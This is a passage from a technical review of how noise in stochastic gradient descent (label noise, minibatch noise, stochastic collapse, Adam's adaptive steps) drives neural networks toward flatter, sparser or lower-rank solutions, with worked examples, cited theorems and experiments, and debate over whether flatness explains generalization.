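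HaoChen and colleagues compared types of noise in a practical network by training VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100. Adding label noise to large-batch training improved validation error by around 15%, as much as switching to small batches. Gaussian noise, even at the best strength, improved it by only around 2%. The experiment supports the claim that the type of noise matters, but the researchers measured error, so it does not show that the better networks were sparser.

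### What happens at a finite noise level

Statisticians often look for sparse solutions with the Lasso, a method that adds a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients to the squared loss. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, showed that label noise has a similar effect without any explicit penalty. They studied a continuous-time model of full-batch gradient descent with label noise, in which each coefficient is a square. In the notation used here, its coefficients tend to reduce

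(1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ, with λ = 2ηδ²/n.

The weights hⱼ are the same as in the sharpness. Because the theorem treats noise of finite size, it also shows how much the noise distorts the solution and when the noise is too strong. Below a certain noise level, the irrelevant coefficients vanish exponentially fast, while the relevant ones keep fluctuating within about √λ of their true values. Above a second, higher level, every coefficient goes to zero and the model no longer fits the data. The theorem does not cover noise between these levels.

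For the two-feature model with η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, λ is 0.005 and the Lasso solution is w = (1.9975, 0), so the distortion is negligible. In continuous time, the noise would set both coefficients to zero only if the label errors exceeded about 14, seven times the target.

Recovery also requires that no irrelevant feature can replace part of the true solution with a lower weighted penalty. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues work out this condition for a single example with two positive inputs, the same setup as the two-feature model. The only solution that meets the condition uses the feature with the smaller input. If the inputs are equal, no solution meets it.

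In a test of the theory on 40 random examples with 100 features, four of them relevant, gradient descent and ordinary minibatch SGD did not recover the sparse solution. With label noise, both recovered it to an accuracy of about 0.0016, which matches the predicted size of the fluctuations.

### Minibatch noise acts before the data are fitted

Minibatch noise can also favour sparse solutions, but only while the loss is still above zero. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) calculated the size of this effect in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*. Their network has coefficients uⱼ² − vⱼ² and starts with all uⱼ and vⱼ equal to α, so every coefficient is initially zero.

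Without noise, the starting scale α determines which solution training reaches. Large values of α lead to the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as in the kernel regime. Very small values lead to the smallest sum of absolute values but make training slow, because the point where all parameters are zero is a saddle of the loss. Minibatch noise has the same effect as a smaller starting scale. Training ends at the solution that noise-free training would have reached from

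αⱼ = α exp(−2γhⱼS),

where γ is the learning rate and S is the area under the training-loss curve, with the loss defined as a quarter of the mean squared error and time as γ times the number of steps.

Each step therefore adds 2γ²hⱼL to the exponent, where L is the current loss. With γ = 0.01 and hⱼ = 1, if the loss starts at 1 and decays exponentially over about 100 steps, the effective scale falls by only 2%. If the loss stays at 1 for 10,000 steps before decaying, the scale falls by a factor of more than 7. Slow convergence makes the final solution sparser, which fits the finding of Andriushchenko and colleagues that long plateaus at a large learning rate produce sparse features.

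When α is small, the selected solution approximately minimizes a weighted sum of absolute coefficients, with weights ½ ln(1/αⱼ). Minibatch noise adds γhⱼS to the jth weight, so it penalizes large inputs the same way label noise does. However, S stops growing once the network has fitted its data, whereas label noise keeps shrinking the effective starting scale for as long as training continues.

Pesme and colleagues trained networks on 40 examples with 100 features, only five of which were relevant. SGD reached a lower validation loss than gradient descent at a range of starting scales. Of two SGD runs that differed only in their random choice of examples, the one with the larger area under its loss curve reached the lower validation loss. The theorem holds with high probability for small enough learning rates. It replaces the real minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same overall strength,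 which is a simplification even for this model.

### Other ways of building the coefficients

Sparsity arises in a diagonal linear network because each coefficient is a product of two parameters. If each were a product of three, the flattest way to produce wⱼ would be to make the three factors equal in size, and the sharpness would then be 3 Σⱼ hⱼ|wⱼ|^(4/3). Because the exponent is above 1, minimising this sum no longer favours sparse solutions. A three-factor version of the two-feature model has its lowest sharpness at w = (1.6, 0.2), where it uses both features and predicts 1.6 on the input (1, 0).

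Aladrah and colleagues used this dependence to choose which coefficient values training favours. They wrote each coefficient as ½v(3u² − v² + 3) and showed that stochastic training then favours −1 and +1. Both derivatives of the coefficient can be zero at these values, just as both derivatives of uv are zero when u = v = 0. In their simulations, the model performed as well as one with a carefully tuned explicit penalty.

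Low rank is the matrix counterpart of sparsity. The *singular values* of a matrix describe how strongly it stretches space in perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A small sum of singular values favours low rank for the same reason that a small sum of absolute coefficients favours sparsity.

A small example is a 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry and three known entries, all equal to 1. A model represents the matrix as a product of two factors, UVᵀ, and is trained on the known entries. If the missing entry is 0, the lowest possible sharpness is about 2.31. If it is 1, the sharpness can fall to 2, the lowest value on the zero-loss set. Minimizing sharpness therefore fills in the missing entry with 1, which makes all four entries equal and gives the matrix rank one, the lowest rank that fits the known entries.

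*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) extended this connection to products of two or more matrices. They proved that minimizing the sharpness is approximately the same as minimizing the sum of the product's singular values, which improves performance on new data. Full matrices therefore still favor low-rank solutions at greater depth, unlike diagonal networks, which cannot mix features and stop favoring sparse solutions as depth increases.

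The proof assumes that the training data consist of linear measurements with the restricted isometry property, which means they roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. The result describes the flattest solutions, and experiments on synthetic data agreed with it. Practical networks have nonlinear layers, and their training data may not satisfy the assumption.

Gradient descent can also produce low-rank solutions without noise. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) trained products of matrices from small initial weights to reproduce a target matrix. Noise-free gradient descent learns the target's singular values from largest to smallest, so the rank rises one step at a time. SGD learned them in the same order and mainly took longer over each step. The exact theory assumes that the layers stay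 balanced and aligned with the target, but experiments without these assumptions gave similar results.

In these experiments every batch contained fresh data, and only one function fits all possible inputs, so noise could not influence which function the network computed at the end of training. The result still matters for interpreting experiments, because a network's low rank may come from small initial weights rather than from drift.

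### Neurons that all compute the same feature

Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, proved that label noise simplifies a class of nonlinear networks. Each network has one hidden layer of m neurons and computes

f(x) = Σⱼ φ(θⱼ·x),

where θⱼ contains the incoming weights of neuron j and φ is the activation function. The outgoing weights are fixed at 1, and all inputs have length 1.

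The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first and third derivatives of φ must be positive everywhere, as they are for φ(z) = z³ + z. The training inputs must also be linearly independent, so there can't be more examples than input dimensions. A further inequality between the first three derivatives of φ controls the speed of convergence.

On the zero-loss set, the sharpness is proportional to the sum of φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)² over all neurons and examples. Consider two neurons with φ(z) = z³ + z and a single example whose target is 2. If one neuron's input is 1 and the other's is 0, the first produces the whole output and the sum is 4² + 1² = 17. If both inputs are 0.68, each neuron produces half of the output and the sum is about 11.5. The equal split is flatter because φ′ rises steeply for large inputs.

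In general, the sharpness can be stationary only if, on each example i, φ″ has the same value for every neuron. Since φ″ is strictly increasing, all neurons must then receive the same input, φ⁻¹(yᵢ/m). Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum of the sharpness, so the drift cannot get stuck at a higher sharpness.

With a small enough learning rate η, label-noise SGD reaches such a solution from any starting point. It takes on the order of 1/(η²σ²) steps, times the logarithm of the desired precision, where σ² is the noise variance. The sharpness falls at a constant rate or faster until SGD nears a stationary point, where the sharpness is convex along the zero-loss set and convergence becomes exponentially fast.

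Here low sharpness spreads the output evenly over all neurons, whereas in the diagonal linear network it concentrates the output in a few coefficients. Both solutions are simple because they use few distinct features. If the incoming weights start within the space spanned by the training inputs, all neurons end up with the same incoming weights, so the network's output depends on a single direction of the input. Otherwise, the neurons agree on the training examples but can differ on new inputs, because training never changes the parts of their weights perpendicular to all the training inputs.

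The theorem holds for any targets, including random ones, so the network would converge to a single feature even if the true function depended on several.

Gatmiry and colleagues also ran small experiments. With ten neurons and three examples in three dimensions, the neurons converged to one feature, as predicted. With six examples in five dimensions, one feature can't fit the data, and the neurons converged to two, the smallest possible number. With 30 neurons and 15 examples in ten dimensions, the neurons gathered into several clusters.

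The theorem does not cover these last two cases, but they are closer to practice. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so its images cannot be linearly independent. The theorem also does not cover ReLU, trained outgoing weights or networks with more than one hidden layer.

### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also simplify a network before it has fitted its data, even at the cost of a higher training loss. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, describe *invariant sets*, which are regions of parameter space that SGD never leaves once it has entered them. They focus on two kinds:

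- **Vanished neurons.** If all incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron are zero, along with its bias, its gradients are zero on every example and it stays switched off. This applies to any activation function with φ(0) = 0, including ReLU.
- **Identical neurons.** If two neurons in the same layer have the same bias and the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradients and stay identical, so together they act as one neuron.

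A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100 invariant sets in which a particular neuron has vanished and 4,950 in which a particular pair of neurons is identical.

Near an invariant set, the noise that moves the parameters toward or away from the set shrinks in proportion to their distance from it. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by a random factor, and the same kind of random multiplication shrinks the parameters of a diagonal linear network. Suppose the gradient increases the distance by 1% per step, while noise adds or subtracts another 20%. A step where noise adds and a step where it subtracts together multiply the distance by 1.21 × 0.81 ≈ 0.98, so the parameters approach the set even though the gradient pushes them away.

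For a single parameter θ with an invariant set at zero, Chen and colleagues proved that SGD's continuous-time approximation is attracted to the set if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

and is not attracted if the sum is negative. L″ is the curvature of the training loss, and D measures the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the noise is strong enough, the condition can hold even where L″ is negative. SGD can then settle at a saddle or a local maximum of the loss, which noise-free training would leave after the slightest disturbance.

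Stochastic collapse is a different process from drift along the zero-loss set. Minibatch noise can cause collapse only before the network has fitted every example.

Chen and colleagues found vanished and redundant neurons in trained deep networks, which brings their work closer to practice than the theorems on diagonal networks. They also analysed a linear network that learns from the outputs of another linear network, and showed that collapse can improve its performance on new data. They use this to explain why a long early period with a large learning rate often helps: strong noise removes unnecessary neurons, and a smaller learning rate then lets the remaining ones fit the data. The same condition implies that excessive noise can also remove neurons the task requires.

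## When does the drift lead to sharper or worse solutions?

The two claims behind a popular explanation of SGD's success can fail independently. The first is that SGD's noise moves networks to flatter solutions, but label noise can make a network with several outputs sharper. The second is that flatter solutions perform better on new data, but some of the flattest solutions of a simple ReLU network are wrong on every input outside the training set.

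### Label noise that makes a network sharper

The proof that label noise reduces sharpness requires the noise covariance C to be proportional to the Hessian H. A network with several outputs has a separate label error for each of them. Write gₖ for the derivatives of output k and σₖ² for the variance of its label error. If the errors are independent, then at a zero-loss solution

H = ⟨Σₖ gₖgₖᵀ⟩ and C = ⟨Σₖ σₖ² gₖgₖᵀ⟩,

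where the angle brackets now denote an average over the training examples. The two matrices are proportional if all the variances are equal. Otherwise, outputs with noisier labels count for more in C than in H, and the proof no longer applies. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, point out that earlier analyses of label noise allowed only one output, so this case could not arise.

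They start from earlier results suggesting that SGD with a small learning rate η behaves as if it minimized

F = L + (η/4) E|∇L_B|²,

where L_B is the loss on a random batch B and E is the average over batches. The average squared length of the batch gradient is the *gradient fluctuation*. As η shrinks, the minima of F approach those minima of L that have the smallest fluctuation. With one example per batch, the fluctuation at a zero-loss solution is ⟨Σₖ σₖ²|gₖ|²⟩, whereas the sharpness is ⟨Σₖ |gₖ|²⟩. For a single output with noise variance δ², the extra term in F is ¼ηδ² tr H, and descending it gives exactly the label-noise drift derived earlier.

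A model with one hidden neuron shows how the two quantities can diverge. Its outputs are a1bx and a2bx, and its only training example has the input 1 and the targets 1 and 7. Fitting the example requires a1 = 1/b and a2 = 7/b, so b can take any nonzero value, and all these solutions compute the same function. The sharpness is 50/b² + 2b², while the fluctuation is

(σ1² + 49σ2²)/b² + (σ1² + σ2²)b².

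| Label noise | b² with the smallest fluctuation | Sharpness there |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in both outputs | 5 | 20 (the minimum) |
| Only in the first output | 1 | 52 |
| Only in the second output | 7 | 21.1 |

SGD's update rule confirms the second row. At a solution, a step with label error ε in the first output changes b² − a1² − a2² by η²ε²(a1² − b²), which is negative when b² exceeds 1. A model that starts at the flattest solution therefore moves away from it. As b² falls from 5 towards 1, a2 rises from 3.1 towards 7 and the sharpness climbs from 20 towards 52. The large weight a2 adds a lot of sharpness but no fluctuation, because the second output's labels contain no errors.

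Xu and colleagues solved the problem exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn. For two layers with weight matrices W1 and W2, the sharpness is

T = |W2|² tr Σx + d tr(W1ΣxW1ᵀ),

where |W2|² is the sum of the squared entries of W2, Σx is the covariance of the inputs, and d is the number of outputs. If Σε is the covariance of the label errors, the fluctuation has the same form, with tr(W2ᵀΣεW2) in place of |W2|² and tr Σε in place of d. The two expressions are proportional if the noise is equal in all output directions. In that case, minimizing the fluctuation leads to the flattest solution.

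When label noise is unequal across outputs, SGD selects a sharper solution, and the sharpness grows without limit as the noise becomes more unequal. Suppose a two-layer network has to copy two independent inputs of unit variance to two outputs. The lowest possible sharpness is 8. If the label errors in one output are 10 times as large as in the other, the formula gives a final sharpness of 18.7. If they are 100 times as large, it gives 146. This happens because the hidden signal for the less noisy output multiplies the large label errors in the gradient of the noisier output's weights. SGD reduces the resulting fluctuations by shrinking that signal, and it enlarges the less noisy output's weights to compensate.

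The theory assumes the objective F rather than deriving it from SGD's steps. In the one-neuron model, F and the update rule predict the same movement. But the six-parameter model of Damian and colleagues, whose parameters circle, shows that F cannot describe SGD in general. The theory also keeps only the leading effect of a small learning rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that very large learning rates might suppress the sharpening again.

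### Tests in nonlinear networks

The experiments compared equal with unequal label noise in several small networks, mostly trained on freshly generated data:

- **Linear network.** A three-layer network learned to copy two inputs. The label errors had a standard deviation of 10 in both outputs, or of 10 in one and 0.1 in the other. With equal noise, the network converged to the minimum sharpness, which is 12 here. With unequal noise, sharpness rose during training. The formula predicts a final value of about 258.
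- **ReLU networks.** One network with four hidden neurons learned from the outputs of a random network with 100. Another, with 128 hidden neurons, learned to classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, with stronger noise on five of the ten classes.
- **Transformer and recurrent network.** Both learned from larger random networks of the same kind. In one comparison, the transformer's label errors were 100 times as large in one output as in the others.

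In all of these networks, more unequal noise led to sharper solutions. The effect levelled off when the noise was very unequal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to such networks converging slowly. The unequal condition also had less total noise, and weaker noise would flatten a network more slowly. But slower flattening can't fully explain the sharper solutions, because sharpness rose during training.

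In another run, Xu and colleagues switched the linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, and its sharpness stopped rising. The effect therefore differs from the progressive sharpening that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found, which also occurs in full-batch training. Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise could also sharpen language models, because a common word such as "the" is often easy to predict from the preceding text, while nouns and verbs are much harder. They did not test this on a language model.

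Their analysis also shows why a rise or fall in sharpness during training is weak evidence that the algorithm favors sharper or flatter solutions. The initial sharpness depends on the initial weights, while the sharpness needed to fit the data depends on the targets. If the uvx model starts at u = v = 0.1, its sharpness is 0.02, but every solution with uv = 1 has a sharpness of at least 2. Any algorithm that fits the data from this start must therefore increase the sharpness, even if it ends at the flattest solution.

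### What Adam reduces instead

Adam reduces a different measure of sharpness because it divides each parameter's step by √vⱼ, where vⱼ is a running average of that parameter's squared gradient. Under label noise of variance δ² in a single output, vⱼ settles near δ²Hⱼⱼ, where Hⱼⱼ is the parameter's own curvature, the jth diagonal entry of the Hessian. Steeper parameters therefore take relatively smaller steps, fluctuate less and contribute less to the drift. The average push is proportional to

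Σⱼ ∇Hⱼⱼ / √Hⱼⱼ = 2∇ Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ.

The sum on the right can also be written tr(Diag(H)^½), where Diag(H) is the Hessian with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. Strictly, Li, Wen and Lyu proved that if the drift stops, it stops where this sum has zero slope along the zero-loss set. They also derived an equation for Adam's movement over about 1/η² steps. The equation tracks the running averages as well as the parameters, because both change on this time scale.

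In practice, the running average usually adapts much faster than the theory assumes. Adam keeps a fraction β₂ of the average at each step. With the common settings η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999, the average covers about 1,000 steps instead of the million that the theory assumes. The analysis also omits weight decay, so it does not cover AdamW, the variant that many language-model developers use.

Adam's measure can favour sparse solutions more strongly than the trace does. In a diagonal linear network whose features all have the same average square, minimizing Adam's measure amounts to minimizing Σⱼ √|wⱼ|, while minimizing the trace amounts to minimizing Σⱼ |wⱼ|. Coefficients of 1 and 1 have the same sum of absolute values as coefficients of 2 and 0, but the square roots sum to 2 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second. Li, Wen and Lyu tested this with 10,000 features, of which 50 affected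 the target. Adam's test loss dropped abruptly to near zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's declined more gradually as the number of examples grew.

The result was the opposite in networks that multiply two or five matrices, where Adam reached a lower value of its own measure than SGD but a higher trace and a higher test error. Adam's measure, unlike the trace, depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, if a Hessian has diagonal entries 4 and 0 and zeros elsewhere, its trace is 4 and Adam's measure is √4 + √0 = 2. Rotating the parameters by 45 degrees changes the diagonal entries to 2 and 2, which leaves the trace at 4 but raises Adam's measure to 2.83. The low-rank result for flat matrix products concerns the trace, so it gives no reason to expect low rank from Adam.

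Minibatch noise affects Adam in another way. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, measure sharpness as the largest rise in the loss when each parameter may change by up to a small amount ρ. To first order, this is ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. They derived a correction to Adam's average step that raises or lowers this sum. With full batches its coefficient is

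β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂),

where β₁ controls the running average of the gradient itself. A negative coefficient favours sharper regions. The common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 give 9 − 999 = −990.

Minibatch noise adds a term that can reverse the effect of β₂. Whether it does depends on how the batch size compares with the *simple noise scale*, the batch size at which the variance of the batch gradient equals the squared length of the full gradient. When β₁ is 0.9, the theory predicts that raising β₂ favours flatter regions if the batch is much smaller than twice this scale, and sharper regions if it is much larger. Cattaneo and Shigida found this reversal in a small transformer trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, until it overfitted. They found a similar pattern in a 280-million-parameter language model after a single pass over 25 billion tokens.

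These results apply to Adam only while the loss still has a gradient. The approximation holds for about 1/η steps and divides by components of the gradient, which are zero on the zero-loss set. The results therefore show that Adam's settings can influence the sharpness of the region that training reaches, but they don't describe how the network drifts after fitting its data.

### The rescaling objection

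Even where training does reduce sharpness, the network may not compute a better function. In the uvx model, for example, rescaling u and v while keeping their product fixed changes the sharpness but none of the predictions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same symmetry in ReLU networks to make any minimum arbitrarily sharper without changing the network's predictions, so a network that performs well can be very sharp.

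The argument does not show that flat solutions can perform badly. Rescaling u and v can also change the sharpness without changing their product w, but the lowest sharpness for a given w is always 2|w|, which depends only on the function. Label noise in a single-output model moves the parameters towards this balanced, lowest-sharpness setting, so it removes most of the difference in sharpness that rescaling creates. Unequal noise across outputs brings the difference back. In the one-neuron model, training reaches the same function with a sharpness of 20 or 52, depending on which labels contain noise.

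### Flattest solutions that memorize

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) examines whether flat solutions can perform badly. The task has d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. The experiments used 30 inputs, which gives about a billion possible examples, and trained on 100 of them.

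Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer in which each hidden neuron has a bias, and suppose that only one neuron is active on a given training example. If its activation is a, its outgoing weight must be 1/a or −1/a to produce the target. The derivative with respect to the outgoing weight is a, and the derivatives with respect to the incoming weights and the bias have a combined squared length of 31/a². The example therefore contributes

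a² + 31/a²

to the average that defines sharpness. The minimum is 2√31, or about 11.1, and Wen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of neurons can achieve less.

Two different networks reach this minimum. One has four active neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs, and is correct on every input. The other has 100 neurons, each responding to only one training example. It memorizes the training set and outputs 0 on every unseen input. Making a neuron this selective can require large incoming weights, but the formula above does not include their size, so memorization adds no sharpness. Once a network has memorized the data this way, the sharpness has no slope that could move it to the correct function.

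Removing the biases changes the result. A neuron without a bias is active on one side of a plane through the origin, so it responds to roughly half of all possible inputs and can't respond to one example alone. Larger incoming weights raise its activation on many examples at once. Wen and colleagues proved that without biases, and with on the order of d log d training examples, every flattest solution has a test error of at most order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. They note that Wu and Su had already obtained similar results.

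They extended the comparison to simplified versions of two normalization layers. Batch normalization divides each neuron's activation by its typical size over the training examples, while layer normalization divides all of a layer's activations on one example by their combined length. To look for flat solutions, they used SAM, an algorithm from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point. With one example per batch and small enough steps, it also reduces the trace of the Hessian along the zero-loss set.

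| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM's solution generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes, on a sufficiently complete training set | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but performed much worse on new inputs. Its test performance began to decline after about 4,000 passes through the data. The same happened when Wen and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, for which they had not proved that flat memorizing solutions exist.

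The network with batch normalization found the relevant features. Its four largest neurons responded almost only to the first two inputs. In one of them, the weights on those inputs each had a size of about 18.6, while the other 28 weights formed a vector of length 0.02. This run did not meet the theorem's condition on the training set, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

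The result for the network with layer normalization is the hardest to explain by sharpness. Memorizing and correct solutions are equally flat in this network, yet SAM found a solution that was correct on almost all inputs. Something other than sharpness must have favoured that solution, whether in the algorithm, the starting point or the path. These experiments also do not establish which solution label noise would reach. SAM and label noise reduce the same quantity when their steps are small, but they can take different paths, and the path can affect which of several equally flat solutions they reach.

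### The case for flatness

Low sharpness provably helps in some settings, including sparse recovery, low-rank recovery, and the ReLU network without biases. In each case, the architecture makes low-sharpness solutions correspond to simple functions, and the target function is simple in the same sense.

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) grants that sharp solutions can perform well in specially constructed examples but argues that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated in practice. It cites a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, who tested more than 40 measures and found that those based on sharpness best predicted performance on new data. It also cites SAM's improvements on several tasks. The layer-normalization experiment weakens the evidence from SAM by showing that SAM can produce a good solution for reasons other than low sharpness.

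Defenders of flatness can avoid the rescaling objection by measuring sharpness differently. *Adaptive sharpness*, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures how much the loss rises when each parameter is changed in proportion to its size. A simple version sums the diagonal entries of the Hessian, each multiplied by the square of its parameter. In the uvx model this gives u²v² + v²u² = 2(uv)², which depends only on the product uv.

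Adaptive sharpness ranks the solutions of the two-feature model differently from the trace. It equals 4w1² + 16w2², which is 16 at w = (0, 1) and w = (2, 0) but only 8 at w = (1, 0.5), where both features contribute equally. SGD with label noise leads to (2, 0), so it would move the model from the solution with the lowest adaptive sharpness to one where it is twice as high.

Measures of this kind have not settled the dispute. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested them mainly on transformers and found that they did not correlate well with performance on new data. They correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate, so sharpness could look like a cause of good performance when the learning rate affects both. In 2026, Cattaneo and Shigida still described the evidence on invariant measures as mixed, but maintained that reducing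 ordinary sharpness often improves performance.

In several of the 2023 comparisons, sharper networks had lower error on data from a different source than the training data. The paper also uses a simple model to show that the right measure of sharpness depends strongly on the data. It also does in the two-feature model, where the solution with the lowest trace is correct if only the first feature generated the target, and the solution with the lowest adaptive sharpness is correct if both features contributed equally.

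## Has the drift been observed in trained networks, including language models?

Researchers have observed the drift in an image classifier and in small networks to which they added noise. For language models, the evidence is indirect and comes from artificial text. To isolate the drift, an experiment has to start with a network that already fits its data, continue training it with noise, and compare the outcome with training without noise. It also has to test the network on new inputs, because the parameters and sharpness can change while the function it computes stays the same.

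### Label noise on a fitted image classifier

In the most direct test, Damian and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They started from two sets of initial weights with which the network classified the training images correctly but performed poorly on test images.

- **Full-batch start.** They trained the network with the full batch for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data). It reached a test accuracy of 76%.
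- **Adversarial start.** They made ten copies of every image, blanked out a random 10% of the pixels in each copy and gave each copy a random label. The network first memorized these 500,000 images and then trained on the true data for 1,000 epochs with a small learning rate. Its test accuracy was only 48%.

From each start they ran SGD for another 1,000 epochs, or about 195,000 steps with batches of 256, flipping labels with a probability of 20% throughout. The first network matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD started from random weights, and the second came within 1% of it. In both cases, test accuracy rose as the estimated sharpness fell. Larger learning rates had a stronger effect, as the theory predicts. Runs with momentum performed better still, which they attribute to momentum's stronger regularization.

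The design rules out several other causes of movement. The runs used no weight decay or data augmentation. Before the flips began, the networks had trained with label smoothing, which replaces each label with a fixed mixture of the correct class and the others. Damian and colleagues chose the mixture so that the expected loss stayed the same when they switched to random flips, so the switch added noise without changing the training objective.

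The comparison with noise-free training is weaker because it rests only on the paper's argument that minibatch SGD would stay at these starting points. That requires an exact fit and a solution that remains stable as the learning rate rises over the first 300 epochs. Running the same schedule with smoothed labels and no flips would separate the effect of the noise from that of the large steps.

Part of the fall in sharpness could also have come from the network's normalization layers. Without weight decay, the weights before such layers keep growing, which lowers the curvature without changing any prediction. This growth could not explain the rise in test accuracy.

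The gain from 48% to nearly the SGD baseline is therefore the best evidence that label noise can move a fitted network to a different function. It does not show that ordinary SGD reaches good solutions this way, because the baseline network started from random weights, had no label flips, and may have found its solution while still fitting the data. Xu and colleagues also showed, using noise that was stronger in some outputs than in others, that label noise does not always reduce sharpness.

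### Jumps between valleys

A different process can select a flat solution earlier in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small fully connected network on MNIST handwritten digits. They used SGD with batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05, saved the network at successive points, and continued training from each point with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, each of these continued runs settled into the valley of the loss where it started.

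To tell whether two branches had ended in the same valley, they compared the test images that each network misclassified. They divided the number of images that both networks got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. If each network makes 100 errors and they share 80, the similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. Comparing weights instead could mislead, because two networks can compute the same function but have very different weights if their neurons are in a different order.

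Early branches ended at solutions that differed from one another, while later branches ended at flatter solutions with lower test loss. After a point that Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, all branches ended at similar solutions. Twenty repeated runs showed the same trend.

They then varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500. Stronger noise, measured by η/B, delayed freezing even after they corrected for the size of the steps. It also led to flatter final solutions, although test accuracy changed little on this easy task.

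In most settings, freezing occurred by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. By contrast, the drift under label noise happens mainly after the network has fitted the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments with large learning rates also concerned the period before fitting.

Yang and colleagues explain the preference with a model of two valleys that are equally deep but differ in curvature. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise is stronger in the sharper valley and the parameters escape from it more easily. Suppose the sharper valley has twice the curvature of the other, and the barrier between them is twice the noise level in the sharper valley. According to the paper's formula, the parameters would spend about 91% of their time in the flatter valley, compared with 67% if the noise were equally strong in both.

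Doubling the noise at this stage would lower the 91% to about 82%, because the parameters would also escape from the flatter valley more often. Yet stronger noise led to flatter solutions in the experiments. The model can explain this because its barrier grows during training, and jumps between the valleys stop once they become slower than the change in the landscape. With stronger noise, the jumps stop later, when the barrier is higher even relative to the noise, so the final preference for the flatter valley is stronger.

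It is less certain that the valleys in the real network are separate pieces of the zero-loss set. Yang and colleagues found loss barriers on interpolation paths between the final solutions, but a curved path might avoid them. Other factors also affect their measure of flatness, which is based on the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. They note that it increased during the noise-free branches, partly because ReLU networks can shift weight between layers without changing their function. Under cross-entropy loss, the network's growing confidence also lowers curvature. Both effects make the size of the increase hard to interpret, although the changing sets of errors show that the function was still changing before it froze.

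An earlier model from the same group does describe movement along a connected set. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, studied a valley with the loss ½λ(x)y², where x is the position along the floor, y is the distance from it and λ(x) is the curvature of the walls. They assumed that the noise across the valley is κ times as strong as the noise along it. In the long run, the time spent near a position is then proportional to λ^(−κ/2). If two equally long stretches have curvatures 8 and 16, SGD in this model spends 1.4 times as long in the flatter one when the noise is isotropic (κ = 1), and 4 times as long when κ = 4.

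They also tilted the floor slightly, so that the lowest point of the loss was no longer the flattest. Weak noise left the parameters at the lowest point. Above a threshold, the noise moved them towards flatter positions with a slightly higher loss, and very strong noise made training diverge. The threshold matters in practice because a real network rarely has a perfectly level valley floor, and the remaining slope can outweigh the drift.

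This model has two parameters and is not a trained network. It imitates minibatches by randomly shifting the whole loss function, so its noise persists at the bottom of the valley, whereas real minibatch noise disappears there when the data set is fitted.

### Slow changes in small networks and animal brains

Neuroscientists have observed a related phenomenon, *representational drift*, in animals. The set of neurons that responds to a given place, image or action gradually changes, even though the environment and the animal's behaviour stay the same. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) asked whether noisy learning among equally good solutions could explain this drift in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*.

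They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor, adding Gaussian noise to the parameters at every step. The loss fell quickly and then stayed roughly constant. Over a much longer period, more and more hidden neurons became inactive on all inputs, and the rest responded to more specific positions. Without added noise, ordinary gradient descent produced no change after the initial fit. Damian and colleagues' experiment lacks this control.

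Ratzon and colleagues repeated the test in 1,151 simulations with different tasks, noise strengths and learning rules, most of them lasting ten million steps. Almost all showed fast learning followed by slow, directed movement at low loss. The type of noise affected the outcome in the way the theory predicts:

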